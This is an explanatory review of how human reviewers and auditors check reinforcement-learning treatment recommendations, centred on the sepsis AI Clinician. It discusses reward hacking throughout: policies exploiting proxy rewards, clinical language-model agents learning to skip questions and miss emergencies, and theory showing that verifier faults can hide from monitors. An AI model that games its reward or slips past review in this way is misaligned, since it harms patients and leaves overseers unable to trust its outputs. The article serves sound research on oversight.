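# Human review of reinforcement learning recommendations in high-stakes decisions

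## How reinforcement learning produces recommendations, and where experts review them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which developers train a system to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward over time. Researchers have applied it to sepsis treatment, mechanical ventilation, radiotherapy and blood-sugar control, among other decisions where a mistake can do lasting harm. Some of these systems control a device directly. Many are decision-support systems, which recommend an action and leave the final decision to a person, called the reviewer. A reviewer can accept a recommendation, override it (change or reject it), or escalate it by asking a senior colleague or a second expert before deciding. Reviewers look at recommendations one at a time, while auditors examine the system's behaviour systematically across many cases.

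Both safeguards assume that a person can recognise a bad recommendation. How reasonable that assumption is depends a good deal on how reinforcement learning produces the recommendations.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ dysfunction. Doctors support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels, but how much of each a given patient needs is not settled. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the AI Clinician, a system that suggests both doses. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), a paper on heart-lung support for children, reports that the AI Clinician has since become a widely used template for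 reinforcement learning on hospital records.

The team used offline reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from records of past human decisions, so it never tried out a dose on a patient. The records came from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. The team trained the system on four fifths of them, then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals.

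RL needs a description of the patient's situation, called the *state*. The team took 48 variables (age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values, treatments so far), divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks, and used a clustering algorithm to group blocks with similar measurements. Each of the 750 resulting groups is one state, and two more states represent discharge and death. The model treats any two patients in the same state identically, even if a doctor at the bedside might notice differences between them.

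Each *action* combines a dose level for each of the two drugs. Each drug has five levels: none, and four ranges that correspond to the quartiles of the doses doctors actually gave. This makes 25 possible actions in every four-hour block. The system excludes other treatments because including them would have required far more data.

The *reward* is the number the training procedure uses to score the outcome. Here it is +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient had died, with no intermediate rewards. For the second group of hospitals, which had no 90-day data, the team used death in hospital instead.

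From the records the team counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and threw out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. With those counts they could compute a *Q-value* for every action in every state: the expected future reward if one takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over all the states s′ that might come next. T is the probability of landing in s′, R is the reward on arrival, and V is the value of being there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. The team set it at 0.99 per four-hour step, so a survival reward of 100 that lies 14 steps ahead, roughly the average length of a record, counts for about 87 today. Leaving the discount aside, an action after which 90% of patients survive has a Q-value of about 80 (90 survivors' worth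 of reward minus 10 deaths' worth).

A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action. Training started from a random policy, computed its values, switched every state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeated these steps until the policy stopped changing. The result is in effect a table with 750 rows and a pair of doses in each. The team built 500 such policies and kept the one with the highest cautious estimate of its value. They made that estimate with off-policy evaluation, a family of methods that use past records to judge how well a policy would have done if doctors had followed it.

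A reviewer would therefore receive two numbers. The team analysed which measurements mattered most to the policy overall. However, in a later reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues agreed that this analysis does not explain the recommendation for an individual patient.

### Why the policy disagrees with doctors

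Supervised learning, a simpler approach than RL, trains a system to copy experts. Developers show the system many situations together with what the doctor did, and it learns to predict the doctor's decision. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* points out that copying takes no account of how the patients fared. RL can learn from mediocre decisions, because the outcomes show which of them went better, and it may recommend something clearly different from what doctors do. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) gives the same reason for preferring RL: designers often want a better policy than the one in the records.

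The AI Clinician's suggested doses often differed from what doctors gave. In the test hospitals, patients received close to the suggested dose of vasopressors 58% of the time, and of fluids about 36% of the time. When the vasopressor doses differed, doctors had given less than suggested in three-quarters of cases. Patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, but would have been on them 30% of the time under the AI Clinician's policy. A doctor who prescribed as those doctors did would have seen a suggested fluid dose that differed from their usual one about two-thirds of the time.

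The designers did put limits on this, such as dropping rare transitions. Their 2019 reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had taken the recommended action. They offer this figure as reassurance, and it is somewhat reassuring, but in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, at most 5% of doctors had taken the recommended action.

Reviewers have to judge which of the policy's departures from normal practice are improvements, because rejecting them all would remove the benefit the policy was built to provide, and accepting them all would provide no safeguard. They can learn little about this from the disagreement itself. The evidence that the AI Clinician's departures were improvements came entirely from past records, and other researchers disputed it soon after publication.

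### Three sources of bad recommendations

A policy can go wrong because the reward measures the wrong thing. Riachi and colleagues give the example of a robot that is supposed to learn to walk. If the reward is forward movement, crawling may score better because it is steadier. In a racing game where the reward was points, a policy learned to circle one spot, hitting targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race. In Riachi and colleagues' hypothetical medical example, a policy also decides which tests to order, and bad results lower its reward. It may stop recommending regular blood tests, so a worsening infection never enters the data. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a review of the field, adds that a reward for short hospital stays can favour sending patients home too early.

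Komorowski and colleagues chose survival as the reward instead of blood pressure. Blood pressure would have given quicker feedback, but trials had shown that treatments that improve such short-term measures can worsen long-term survival. The survival reward still leaves out secondary aims, such as a shorter stay.

Patient records can also make a helpful treatment look harmful. Sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often. If the state description does not fully capture how sick they were, treatment will look harmful even where it helps (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*). The reward may be exactly right, but the estimate of which actions lead to it is wrong. Auditors need clinical experts partly because no statistical test can establish that the records contain every factor that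 influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Someone who knows the disease has to judge that.

The third source is too little data. When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard algorithm to sepsis records, the policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the worst organ-failure scores, which doctors would find absurd. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the estimated value of treating them was low. The records held no comparable untreated patients whose outcomes could lower the estimated value of withholding treatment. Offline RL tends to overestimate the value of actions that the data barely cover. The AI Clinician's minimum of five observed transitions was a defence against this.

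Strictly speaking, *reward hacking* refers only to exploiting a faulty reward, which means earning high reward in a way that fails the purpose the reward was meant to measure. The distinction matters mostly because each problem needs a different fix. Designers can fix a faulty reward by rewriting it, but not by adding more records. If the data is thin, they can collect more records or ban poorly supported actions. Correcting a misleading pattern may require a variable that nobody recorded.

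Actual cases are harder to attribute to a single source. Riachi and colleagues discuss an earlier sepsis policy that also undertreated the sickest patients. Its reward included a penalty for high organ-failure scores. Its designers blamed the small number of severe cases. Gottesman and colleagues attributed this to the penalty, which lowered the reward for every severely ill patient who received treatment, combined with the lack of untreated patients for comparison. Both explanations may well be partly right. Another of their examples fits none of the three sources neatly. A policy that could decide only about intubation recommended it far more than doctors did, and the excess disappeared once they added fluids and vasopressors to its options. A reviewer at the bedside would see all of these faults the same way, as a dose or procedure that seems odd for the patient.

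### Language models that give clinical advice

Developers also use RL to train language models, programs that generate text, to answer medical questions or to question patients before giving advice. The reward for these systems usually does not come from patient outcomes. In mathematics and programming, a *verifier*, an automatic check such as a test, can mark an answer right or wrong. A free-text medical answer is harder to mark because it may be partly correct, incomplete, or sound apart from one dangerous error. *ConRub-Med* (2026) points out that involving physicians in every case costs too much. Developers usually use a rubric instead, a list of criteria that another language model checks.

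*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a Chinese medical model, describes scoring answers with a rubric in which each clause has a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each clause. Software then adds the weights of the clauses met and rescales the total so that scores from different rubrics are comparable. In an invented example, a rubric gives +10 for advising emergency care, +5 for asking about current medicines and −10 for suggesting a drug the patient is allergic to. An answer that meets only the first clause totals 10 on a range from −10 to 15, which rescales to 0.8.

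With this kind of reward, the first source of error is the main concern, because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge accepts. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) cites work in medicine and science where training with weak verifiers produced gains in reward that did not show up in reference judges' scores. Even strong rubric-based verifiers sometimes preferred answers that judges without a rubric rated lower.

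A model can also reach an acceptable answer through a poor process. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) built three simulated tasks (medication refills, acute diagnosis and dose adjustment) in which a model asks for findings, with a small penalty per question, and then commits to an action. When the reward depended only on the outcome and these penalties, average reward often rose while the model asked fewer and fewer questions, sometimes only one, and failed on rare emergencies. In one simulated case of high-risk abdominal pain, the trained model committed after one finding, while the best possible procedure collected four before choosing emergency treatment. The diagnostic test set held only two high-risk cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain. When the model's earlier training examples lacked a rare type of dangerous case, RL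 did not reliably fix the gap, which resembles the thin-data problem in hospital records. A guess and a well-founded conclusion can produce the same recommendation, so reviewers need the list of questions the model asked, and time to read it, to tell them apart.

### Three points of review

People can examine an RL system before anyone uses it, each time it makes a recommendation, and afterwards from its logs. Zhao arranges the evidence for medical RL in a similar order: checks of the problem definition and the data, stress tests, prospective studies, and monitoring after launch.

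An audit before use can cover the reward, the records and the policy's behaviour in situations that experts consider dangerous. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined the AI Clinician's behaviour in four hazardous scenarios, which they defined from expert opinion and the literature. One was giving no vasopressor and almost no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. They counted how often the policy and the doctors in the records made each hazardous decision, added a 30-point penalty to the reward for such decisions, and retrained the system. A bedside reviewer cannot make such a change, but this kind of audit covers only the hazards that someone thought of beforehand.

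At the second point, the reviewer sees one recommendation for one patient and decides what to do. This is what most people mean by a "human in the loop", and several laws rely on a version of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes it from a human *on* the loop, who monitors the system and steps in only for exceptions, and a human *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. A person on the loop needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from unusual ones, and such a signal is hard to find when the policy is meant to depart from usual practice.

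Once a reviewer is involved, patient outcomes no longer depend only on the quality of the policy. Doctors accept, modify, delay or ignore recommendations, and Zhao argues that researchers should evaluate the joint behaviour of doctor and software. They seldom do. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) is typical. Its ethical statement leaves treatment decisions under clinicians' oversight, but its experiments used only past records, and no clinician reviewed anything in real time. According to Zhao's review, retrospective work of this kind still dominates the field.

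The review of logs comes last. Hospitals can record what the system recommended, how the screen presented it, how long the reviewer took, and whether an override or escalation followed. Records from hundreds of patients can show that a policy undertreats one group or that doctors have stopped overriding it, which a single case cannot show. Zhao recommends that a marked change in these figures trigger a new review or a return to the earlier version. The drawback is that the patients in the log have already been treated.

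### Automation bias and how to score a reviewer

The best-known threat to the second point of review is *automation bias*, people's tendency to follow a machine's advice when their own evidence should have led them to reject it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Psychologists first described it in aviation, long before current AI. Their formal definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, covers omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction.

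*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* shows how much software alerts can affect prescribing errors, although the software it tested did not use RL. Compared with no alerts, correct drug alerts reduced errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. Reliance on the software plausibly explains both effects, so telling reviewers to trust it less would not obviously help.

Two rates describe how well a reviewer does. The *detection rate* is the share of flawed recommendations that the reviewer stops, and the *false-rejection rate* is the share of sound ones they stop. Suppose a policy makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are flawed, and a doctor stops 8 of the flawed ones and 18 of the 90 sound ones. The detection rate is 80% and the false-rejection rate is 20%. Even with these rates, more than two thirds of the doctor's 26 rejections are of sound recommendations. Either rate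 means little without the other, since a doctor who rejects everything detects every flaw.

A low detection rate does not prove automation bias either, because the doctor may not have known better. To separate the two, researchers can record the doctor's judgement before showing the advice, then count how often the doctor abandons a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, takes this measure from earlier reviews. All of these measures also require someone to decide which recommendations are flawed. That is easy when the patient is allergic to the recommended drug, but often not when the recommendation is a fluid dose in sepsis, because specialists disagree about the right amount.

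## What theory says reviewers and audits can catch

Reviewers and auditors would have much less to do if designers could write rewards that are safe to maximise. According to one theorem, this is almost never possible, although the theorem's conditions matter.

### Hackable rewards

The theorem distinguishes the *true reward*, which would measure exactly what the designers want, from the *proxy reward*, which is the one they train on. The AI Clinician's +100 for a patient alive after 90 days is a proxy for good care. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

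J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

where J is the total reward a policy can expect to earn. Switching from π′ to π raises the number the designers can see and makes the real result worse. If the policies under consideration include no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and improving the proxy can never do harm.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although the robot may skip the kitchen, it can't raise its score by cleaning fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

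Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies has room for small changes to action probabilities in every direction, a proxy is unhackable on that set only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The set of all policies that choose actions from the current state alone has this room. So does the set of policies that score close to the best possible on the proxy, so considering only well-trained policies doesn't help. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current step.

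A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that state times the reward for doing so, with later visits counting for less. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these visit counts. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. If the set of permitted policies allows small changes in every direction, that change gives another permitted policy.

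The theorem does not cover the AI Clinician if one counts only policies that fix a single dose pair for each state, because there are finitely many of them (25 to the power of 750). For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues show that an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. But the proof constructs the proxy by changing the true reward until two policies tie, so a designer would need to know the true reward to construct it this way.

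A correct reward would not be enough either. The AI Clinician's Q-values also depend on estimated probabilities of what happens next, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the argument to errors in those estimates. On large sets of policies, a wrong model of the environment will almost always rank some pair of policies incorrectly, and in this case even finite sets offer no general guarantee against it. The argument therefore covers faults caused by thin or misleading records as well as faults in the reward.

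The definition counts any reversal, however small, including cases where the proxy undervalues an excellent policy that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make the related criticism that theory in this area typically does not distinguish suboptimal results from disastrous ones. They propose comparing a policy with what would happen if nobody deployed it.

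The amount of optimisation matters too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods in which one setting controls how strongly the system optimises the proxy. It proves under fairly general conditions that, as this setting increases, the true reward switches between rising and falling at most once. Where the true reward rises and then falls, good results at low settings give no assurance about results at higher ones.

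### Harm measured against current practice

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the earlier definition too restrictive to be useful. They start from a *base policy*, which in a hospital could be what doctors do now. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

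This definition yields a guarantee. Measure both gains over the base policy in standard deviations, let r be the correlation, and let χ² measure how far the new policy's mix of states and actions has moved from the old one. Then, provided the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. For the same proxy gain, this bound falls as the policy departs further from practice. At a χ² of 4 it is −0.25, so a true gain is no longer guaranteed.

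Their simulated insulin task shows why a bedside reviewer may miss this kind of departure. The proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision, yet typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. A reviewer who compares each dose with the usual dose would see only small, defensible differences. An auditor who follows whole courses of treatment has a better chance of finding the fault, because it shows in the patients' eventual glucose levels.

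### Review as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat picking out flawed recommendations as a problem in signal detection, a theory of how people and instruments tell a signal from noise. Flawed recommendations look worse to the reviewer on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap in how they look. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the standard version of the theory, which has two quantities. *Sensitivity* (d′) is how far apart the two groups' averages are, in standard deviations. The *criterion* is how strong the evidence must be before the reviewer stops a recommendation.

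A stricter or laxer criterion trades one kind of error for the other. Only better information or more skill raises d′.

For realistic numbers, take a detection rate of 83% and a false-rejection rate of 29%, which Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, measured with invented sepsis recommendations. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.5. Now suppose that 2% of a policy's recommendations are unsafe. Out of 10,000:

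| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 166 | 34 | 200 |
| Sound | 2,842 | 6,958 | 9,800 |
| Total | 3,008 | 6,992 | 10,000 |

Only 166 of the 3,008 stopped recommendations (about 5.5%) are unsafe, so the reviewer stops roughly 17 sound recommendations for every unsafe one. The reviewer also lets through 17% of the unsafe recommendations. Review still reduces the share of recommendations that are unsafe from 2% beforehand to about 0.5% among those that pass.

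The figure is low because flaws are rare. In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and about 59% of stops would be justified at the same rates of detection and false rejection. To reach 50% when 2% are unsafe, the reviewer would have to cut false rejections from 29% to 1.7% without missing any more flaws.

To stop a recommendation, a doctor rechecks the chart, perhaps calls a senior colleague, and writes down a reason. If about 94% of that work concerns sound advice, most people would start to do less of it, and under the theory they would be right to. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes how the best criterion depends on how common the signal is and how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose missing an unsafe recommendation is ten times as bad as stopping a sound one. If 2% of recommendations are unsafe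 and d′ is 1.5, the reviewer who minimises total harm stops only about 38% of unsafe recommendations and 3.5% of sound ones.

A low detection rate can therefore be a sensible response to rare flaws and need not involve automation bias. Improving a policy can also weaken its review, because as flaws become rarer, an ideal reviewer flags recommendations less readily and misses a larger share of the remaining flaws. Real reviewers may adjust more slowly than an ideal one, or too much.

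### The reviewer's dilemma

Since these policies are meant to improve on normal practice, a doctor can neither reject every departure from it nor accept them all on trust. Festor and colleagues call a version of this problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which the system's advice is better on average but occasionally worse, and its users cannot see why it makes a particular recommendation.

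Some arithmetic shows when review is worth having. Consider only recommendations that depart from what the doctor would have done, and suppose again that 2% are unsafe. Each sound departure brings a benefit of 1 if the doctor follows it, each unsafe one does harm h, and rejection returns the patient to usual care, which counts as zero. The average value per recommendation is then:

- accept everything: 0.98 − 0.02h
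- review at 83% and 29%: 0.70 − 0.0034h
- reject everything: 0

Review is the best option only when h is between about 17 and 205. If an unsafe departure does less than 17 times as much harm as a sound one does good, this reviewer removes more benefit than harm, and the hospital would do better without review (or with a reviewer who stops far less). Above 205, the harm from the 17% of unsafe recommendations that the reviewer misses outweighs all the benefit, and the hospital should switch the system off. Many medical decisions may well fall within this wide range, but nobody can tell whether a given policy does without some estimate of its benefit.

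The calculation also shows why "this isn't what I would do" is a poor reason to reject a recommendation. It is true of every recommendation in this group, so a reviewer with no other information rejects sound and unsafe ones at the same rate (d′ = 0) and never beats the better of the two simple rules. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise measures people's sensitivity only on cases where their first decision differed from the advice.

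Designers can ease the reviewer's dilemma by penalising departures from the base policy during training. In simulations by Laidlaw and colleagues, training with a χ² penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought in the insulin task, and about 11% in a pandemic-control task. Both figures come from the best setting of the penalty, which is easier to find in a simulator, where the true reward is known, than in a hospital.

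### Confidence scores and outcome feedback

Showing reviewers how confident the system is may not help them if its reward is faulty. For a policy like the AI Clinician's, the natural confidence score is the gap between the Q-value of the recommended dose and that of the next best. A Q-value estimates future *proxy* reward, so if the reward is faulty, a large gap means only that the recommended dose exploits the fault well.

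Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a sharp version of this for language models that learn from a verifier. If the verifier accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones, the same set of accepted answers could be all correct or include errors. The rewards are identical in both cases, so the complete training record has the same distribution, including the probabilities the model assigned to its own answers. Any alarm computed from that record therefore goes off equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate and d′ is again zero. More data from the same verifier does not help, but outside information about which answers are correct does. Moya and colleagues obtain it by auditing some of the responses during training.

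Scores are better at detecting recommendations based on little data. A count of similar patients who received the recommended dose helps reviewers judge how far to trust the estimate. But the count would be low for both a useful new treatment and a baseless one, so reviewers can't use it to tell them apart.

A score that provides some independent information about correctness would considerably increase the share of stops that are justified. Suppose it flags 10% of recommendations, and those include 80% of the unsafe ones. If the doctor reviews only the flagged cases, and still stops 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, about 35% of stops are justified instead of 5.5%. However, the overall detection rate falls to 66%, because nobody reviews the unsafe recommendations that the score misses.

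Telling reviewers a system's overall accuracy can even do harm. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) told 48 doctors and final-year students that a system for classifying heart sounds had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its actual accuracy in steps from 90% to zero. It was not presented as an RL system. Participants' accuracy with the system fell from 81% to 58%, although the half who first judged each sound alone did not get worse at these unaided judgements. Only 12.5% reported afterwards, without prompting, that the system had deteriorated. Participants' confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the system, and the researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt their own judgement first.

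The other remedy is to let reviewers learn from results, which works best when results come quickly and depend heavily on the decision. Neither is true in sepsis. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of patients die after a sound recommendation and 30% after an unsafe one. About 0.5% of the recommendations that passed review were unsafe. If the patient dies, the probability that the recommendation was unsafe rises to about 0.7%, and if the patient survives, it falls to about 0.4%. A doctor could follow hundreds of recommendations without learning much about which kind to distrust.

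Pooling cases across a hospital gives more statistical power, but distinguishing 20% from 30% mortality at the usual 5% significance and 80% power still takes roughly 290 patients in each of two groups, and someone must already suspect which recommendations belong in the second group. Reviewers learn even less from rejected recommendations, because once a doctor has overridden a dose, nobody finds out what it would have done. A reviewer who rejects too many sound recommendations may therefore never learn from experience that they are doing so.

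### How many cases an auditor must read

Auditors avoid some of these problems because they can take their time and look at many cases together, but they have to decide how many to sample. If a flaw affects a share p of cases and the auditor draws n cases at random, the chance of drawing at least one flawed case is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, the auditor needs 299 cases for that chance to be at least 95%.

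An auditor can miss a flawed case that appears in the sample. If the auditor recognises 83% of flawed cases, the effective rate drops from 1% to 0.83%, and the sample has to grow to about 360. That sample would contain three or four flawed cases on average, of which the auditor would recognise three. An auditor who also had the 29% false-rejection rate would flag about 103 sound cases as well, and would need a further test, such as a panel of specialists, to separate the flawed cases from the sound ones.

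If an auditor checks 299 random cases and finds no flaws, they can say with 95% confidence that the flaw rate is below 1%. A system that makes 100,000 recommendations a year could still produce nearly a thousand flawed ones. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the auditor needs about ten times as many flawless cases (2,995), and for one in ten thousand, about a hundred times as many (29,956).

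These figures assume that every case is an independent draw, but flaws in a learned policy tend to cluster. The AI Clinician's records contained about 14 four-hour blocks per patient, so an auditor who reads 299 recommendations from complete records sees only about 21 patients. If the policy fails throughout the stay of one patient in a hundred, the auditor has about a 19% chance of seeing such a patient, compared with 95% if the cases were independent.

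Sampling individual recommendations from across the hospital fixes that, but a policy may still be reliable for nearly all patients and fail badly for one rare group, which is harder to detect. If that group makes up one case in 5,000 and the policy gets half of them wrong, the overall failure rate is one in 10,000, and a random audit needs 29,956 cases for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. An auditor who suspected this group and sampled only from it would need five cases for a 97% chance. The four hazardous scenarios that Festor, Jia and colleagues defined for the AI Clinician target suspected faults in the same way. This greatly reduces the number of cases to review, provided that someone has thought of the right scenario.

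Past records can also be the wrong source for the sample. In the simulations by Laidlaw and colleagues, the policies that hacked their reward usually did so in situations that were very unlikely under the base policy. In their traffic task, for example, automated cars stopped indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. Even a large random sample of ordinary driving would contain almost no such cases. An auditor with only hospital records has the same difficulty, because the records show the conditions patients reached under doctors' decisions, and several days of the policy's decisions might lead to different ones.

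## Audits of learned policies against patient records

Before a hospital tries a learned policy on anyone, auditors can compare it only with records of patients whom doctors treated. They can estimate from the records how patients would have fared under the policy, check whether patients did better when their doctors' decisions matched it, read individual cases, or count the recommendations that experts consider dangerous. Auditors have found faults in sepsis policies by reading cases and examining recommendations closely. The estimates and outcome comparisons have sometimes made bad policies look good, including a policy of never treating anyone.

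### How withholding treatment came to look good

The policy that Gottesman and colleagues trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. This recommendation came from an ordinary calculation on real records, which can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose 200 patients are in the state with the worst organ failure. Doctors give 195 of them high doses, and 78 of those patients (40%) die. If each survivor counts as +100 and each death as −100, the average reward after a high dose is 20. The other five receive almost nothing and all survive, perhaps because their doctors could see that they were already recovering. The average reward after minimal treatment is 100.

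Training selects the action with the higher value, so the policy recommends minimal treatment for everyone in that state, including patients like the 195 who were not recovering.

The mistake comes from a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Here the confounder is whatever the doctors saw that was missing from the state description. More records from the same hospital would not help, because its doctors would still treat the sickest patients most aggressively.

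The policy would not be much safer if the records held no untreated patients in that state, because any overestimate above 20 for withholding treatment would be enough for the policy to recommend it.

Gottesman and colleagues also found that recommendations could depend heavily on an arbitrary choice. They sorted patients' measurements into 100 states with a clustering algorithm that starts from random positions, trained a policy, and repeated the procedure from four other random starts. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. An auditor can run this check without knowing which treatment is right. Policies that conflict this often can't all recommend the best treatment, unless the choice hardly matters.

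### Importance sampling

One would hope that a test on fresh records would expose a policy that abandons the sickest patients. Most off-policy evaluation methods build on *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. For a patient who went through states s₁, s₂ and so on, and received actions a₁, a₂ and so on, the weight is

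w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_doc(a₁|s₁)] × [π_new(a₂|s₂) / π_doc(a₂|s₂)] × …

where π_doc is the probability that doctors take that action in that state, and π_new is the probability that the new policy does. The estimated value of the policy is the average of each patient's reward times their weight. A common variant, *weighted importance sampling*, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias.

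Suppose 100 patients in the same state each face two decisions, and doctors treat with a probability of 80% each time. Survival scores 100 and death scores −100, so if 30 patients die, the doctors' policy has a value of 40. When a policy that never treats is evaluated on the same records, any patient treated at either decision gets a weight of zero, because the new policy would not have treated them. About four patients went untreated both times, and each gets a weight of (1/0.2) × (1/0.2) = 25. If all four survive, the estimate is 4 × 25 × 100 / 100 = 100, and never treating appears far better than what the doctors did. If one of the four dies, the estimate drops to 50.

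The method gives the right answer on average if, within each state, the doctors' choice to treat is unrelated to how the patient was going to fare anyway. In the example, the four untreated patients were presumably the healthiest, so the condition fails. Even if the condition held, the estimate would be unreliable, because one death among the hundred patients moves it by 50 points.

Real stays involve many more than two decisions. If doctors took the recommended action 80% of the time, only about 5% of stays with 13 decisions would match the policy throughout. Of Gottesman and colleagues' 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks instead of 13. Even under a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

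On these data, one version of weighted importance sampling gave a higher score to the policy of never treating than to either the learned policy or the doctors. The unweighted versions gave values many orders of magnitude beyond the possible range of −100 to +100.

Another approach is to estimate how patients move from state to state and then calculate the policy's value in that model. This gave much steadier results, but they were far too high. With the team's discount factor, a value of about 50 corresponds to no deaths. The model put the learned policy at around 70, as if every patient survived and also left intensive care in about half the usual time. A method that combines the model with importance sampling ranked the learned policy above the doctors, but the model's errors also inflate this method's estimates. The apparent advantage disappeared when the team left the model out.

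Gottesman and colleagues recommend that researchers always report how many patients contribute to an estimate and keep learned policies close to what doctors do. The further a policy departs from practice, the fewer records there are to test it on, so auditors know least about the recommendations that a reviewer will find hardest to judge.

The weights also depend on π_doc, which auditors have to estimate. Riachi and colleagues discuss a study of policies for ordering blood tests in which random ordering often scored better than the doctors. One random policy ordered a test only 1% of the time, less often than the doctors did, yet appeared to gather more information. Riachi and colleagues suspect that a poor estimate of how often doctors order tests caused these results.

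### A simulator with a known answer

With real records, nobody can tell how far an estimate of a learned policy's performance is from the truth, because nobody has followed the policy. Riachi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Oberst and Sontag avoided this problem by building a simple sepsis simulator. Each simulated patient had four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), each low, medium or high. The simulated doctor followed the best policy for the simulator, except that it took a random action 5% of the time.

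Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 simulated stays, deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, and trained a policy on what remained. They estimated the policy's value by weighted importance sampling, by a model learned from the records, and by a method that replays each patient's course under the new policy. All three estimates were high, but the policy performed poorly when run in the simulator.

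In one case, a patient had normal vital signs but dangerously low glucose, and the policy recommended stopping treatment. Neither the policy nor the learned model had glucose data, and patients whose other signs are normal usually recover, so the model predicted that this patient would too. A doctor at the bedside who saw the glucose reading could easily have rejected the recommendation.

Oberst and Sontag also repeated the test with no variables hidden. Importance sampling on fresh records came close to the true value, but the learned model still overestimated it, so missing variables explain only part of the overestimate. The simulator is much simpler than a patient, and the experiment doesn't show how large the error would be in a hospital. But all the estimates failed when a relevant variable was missing, so agreement between several evaluation methods is weak evidence if they all rely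 on the same incomplete records.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

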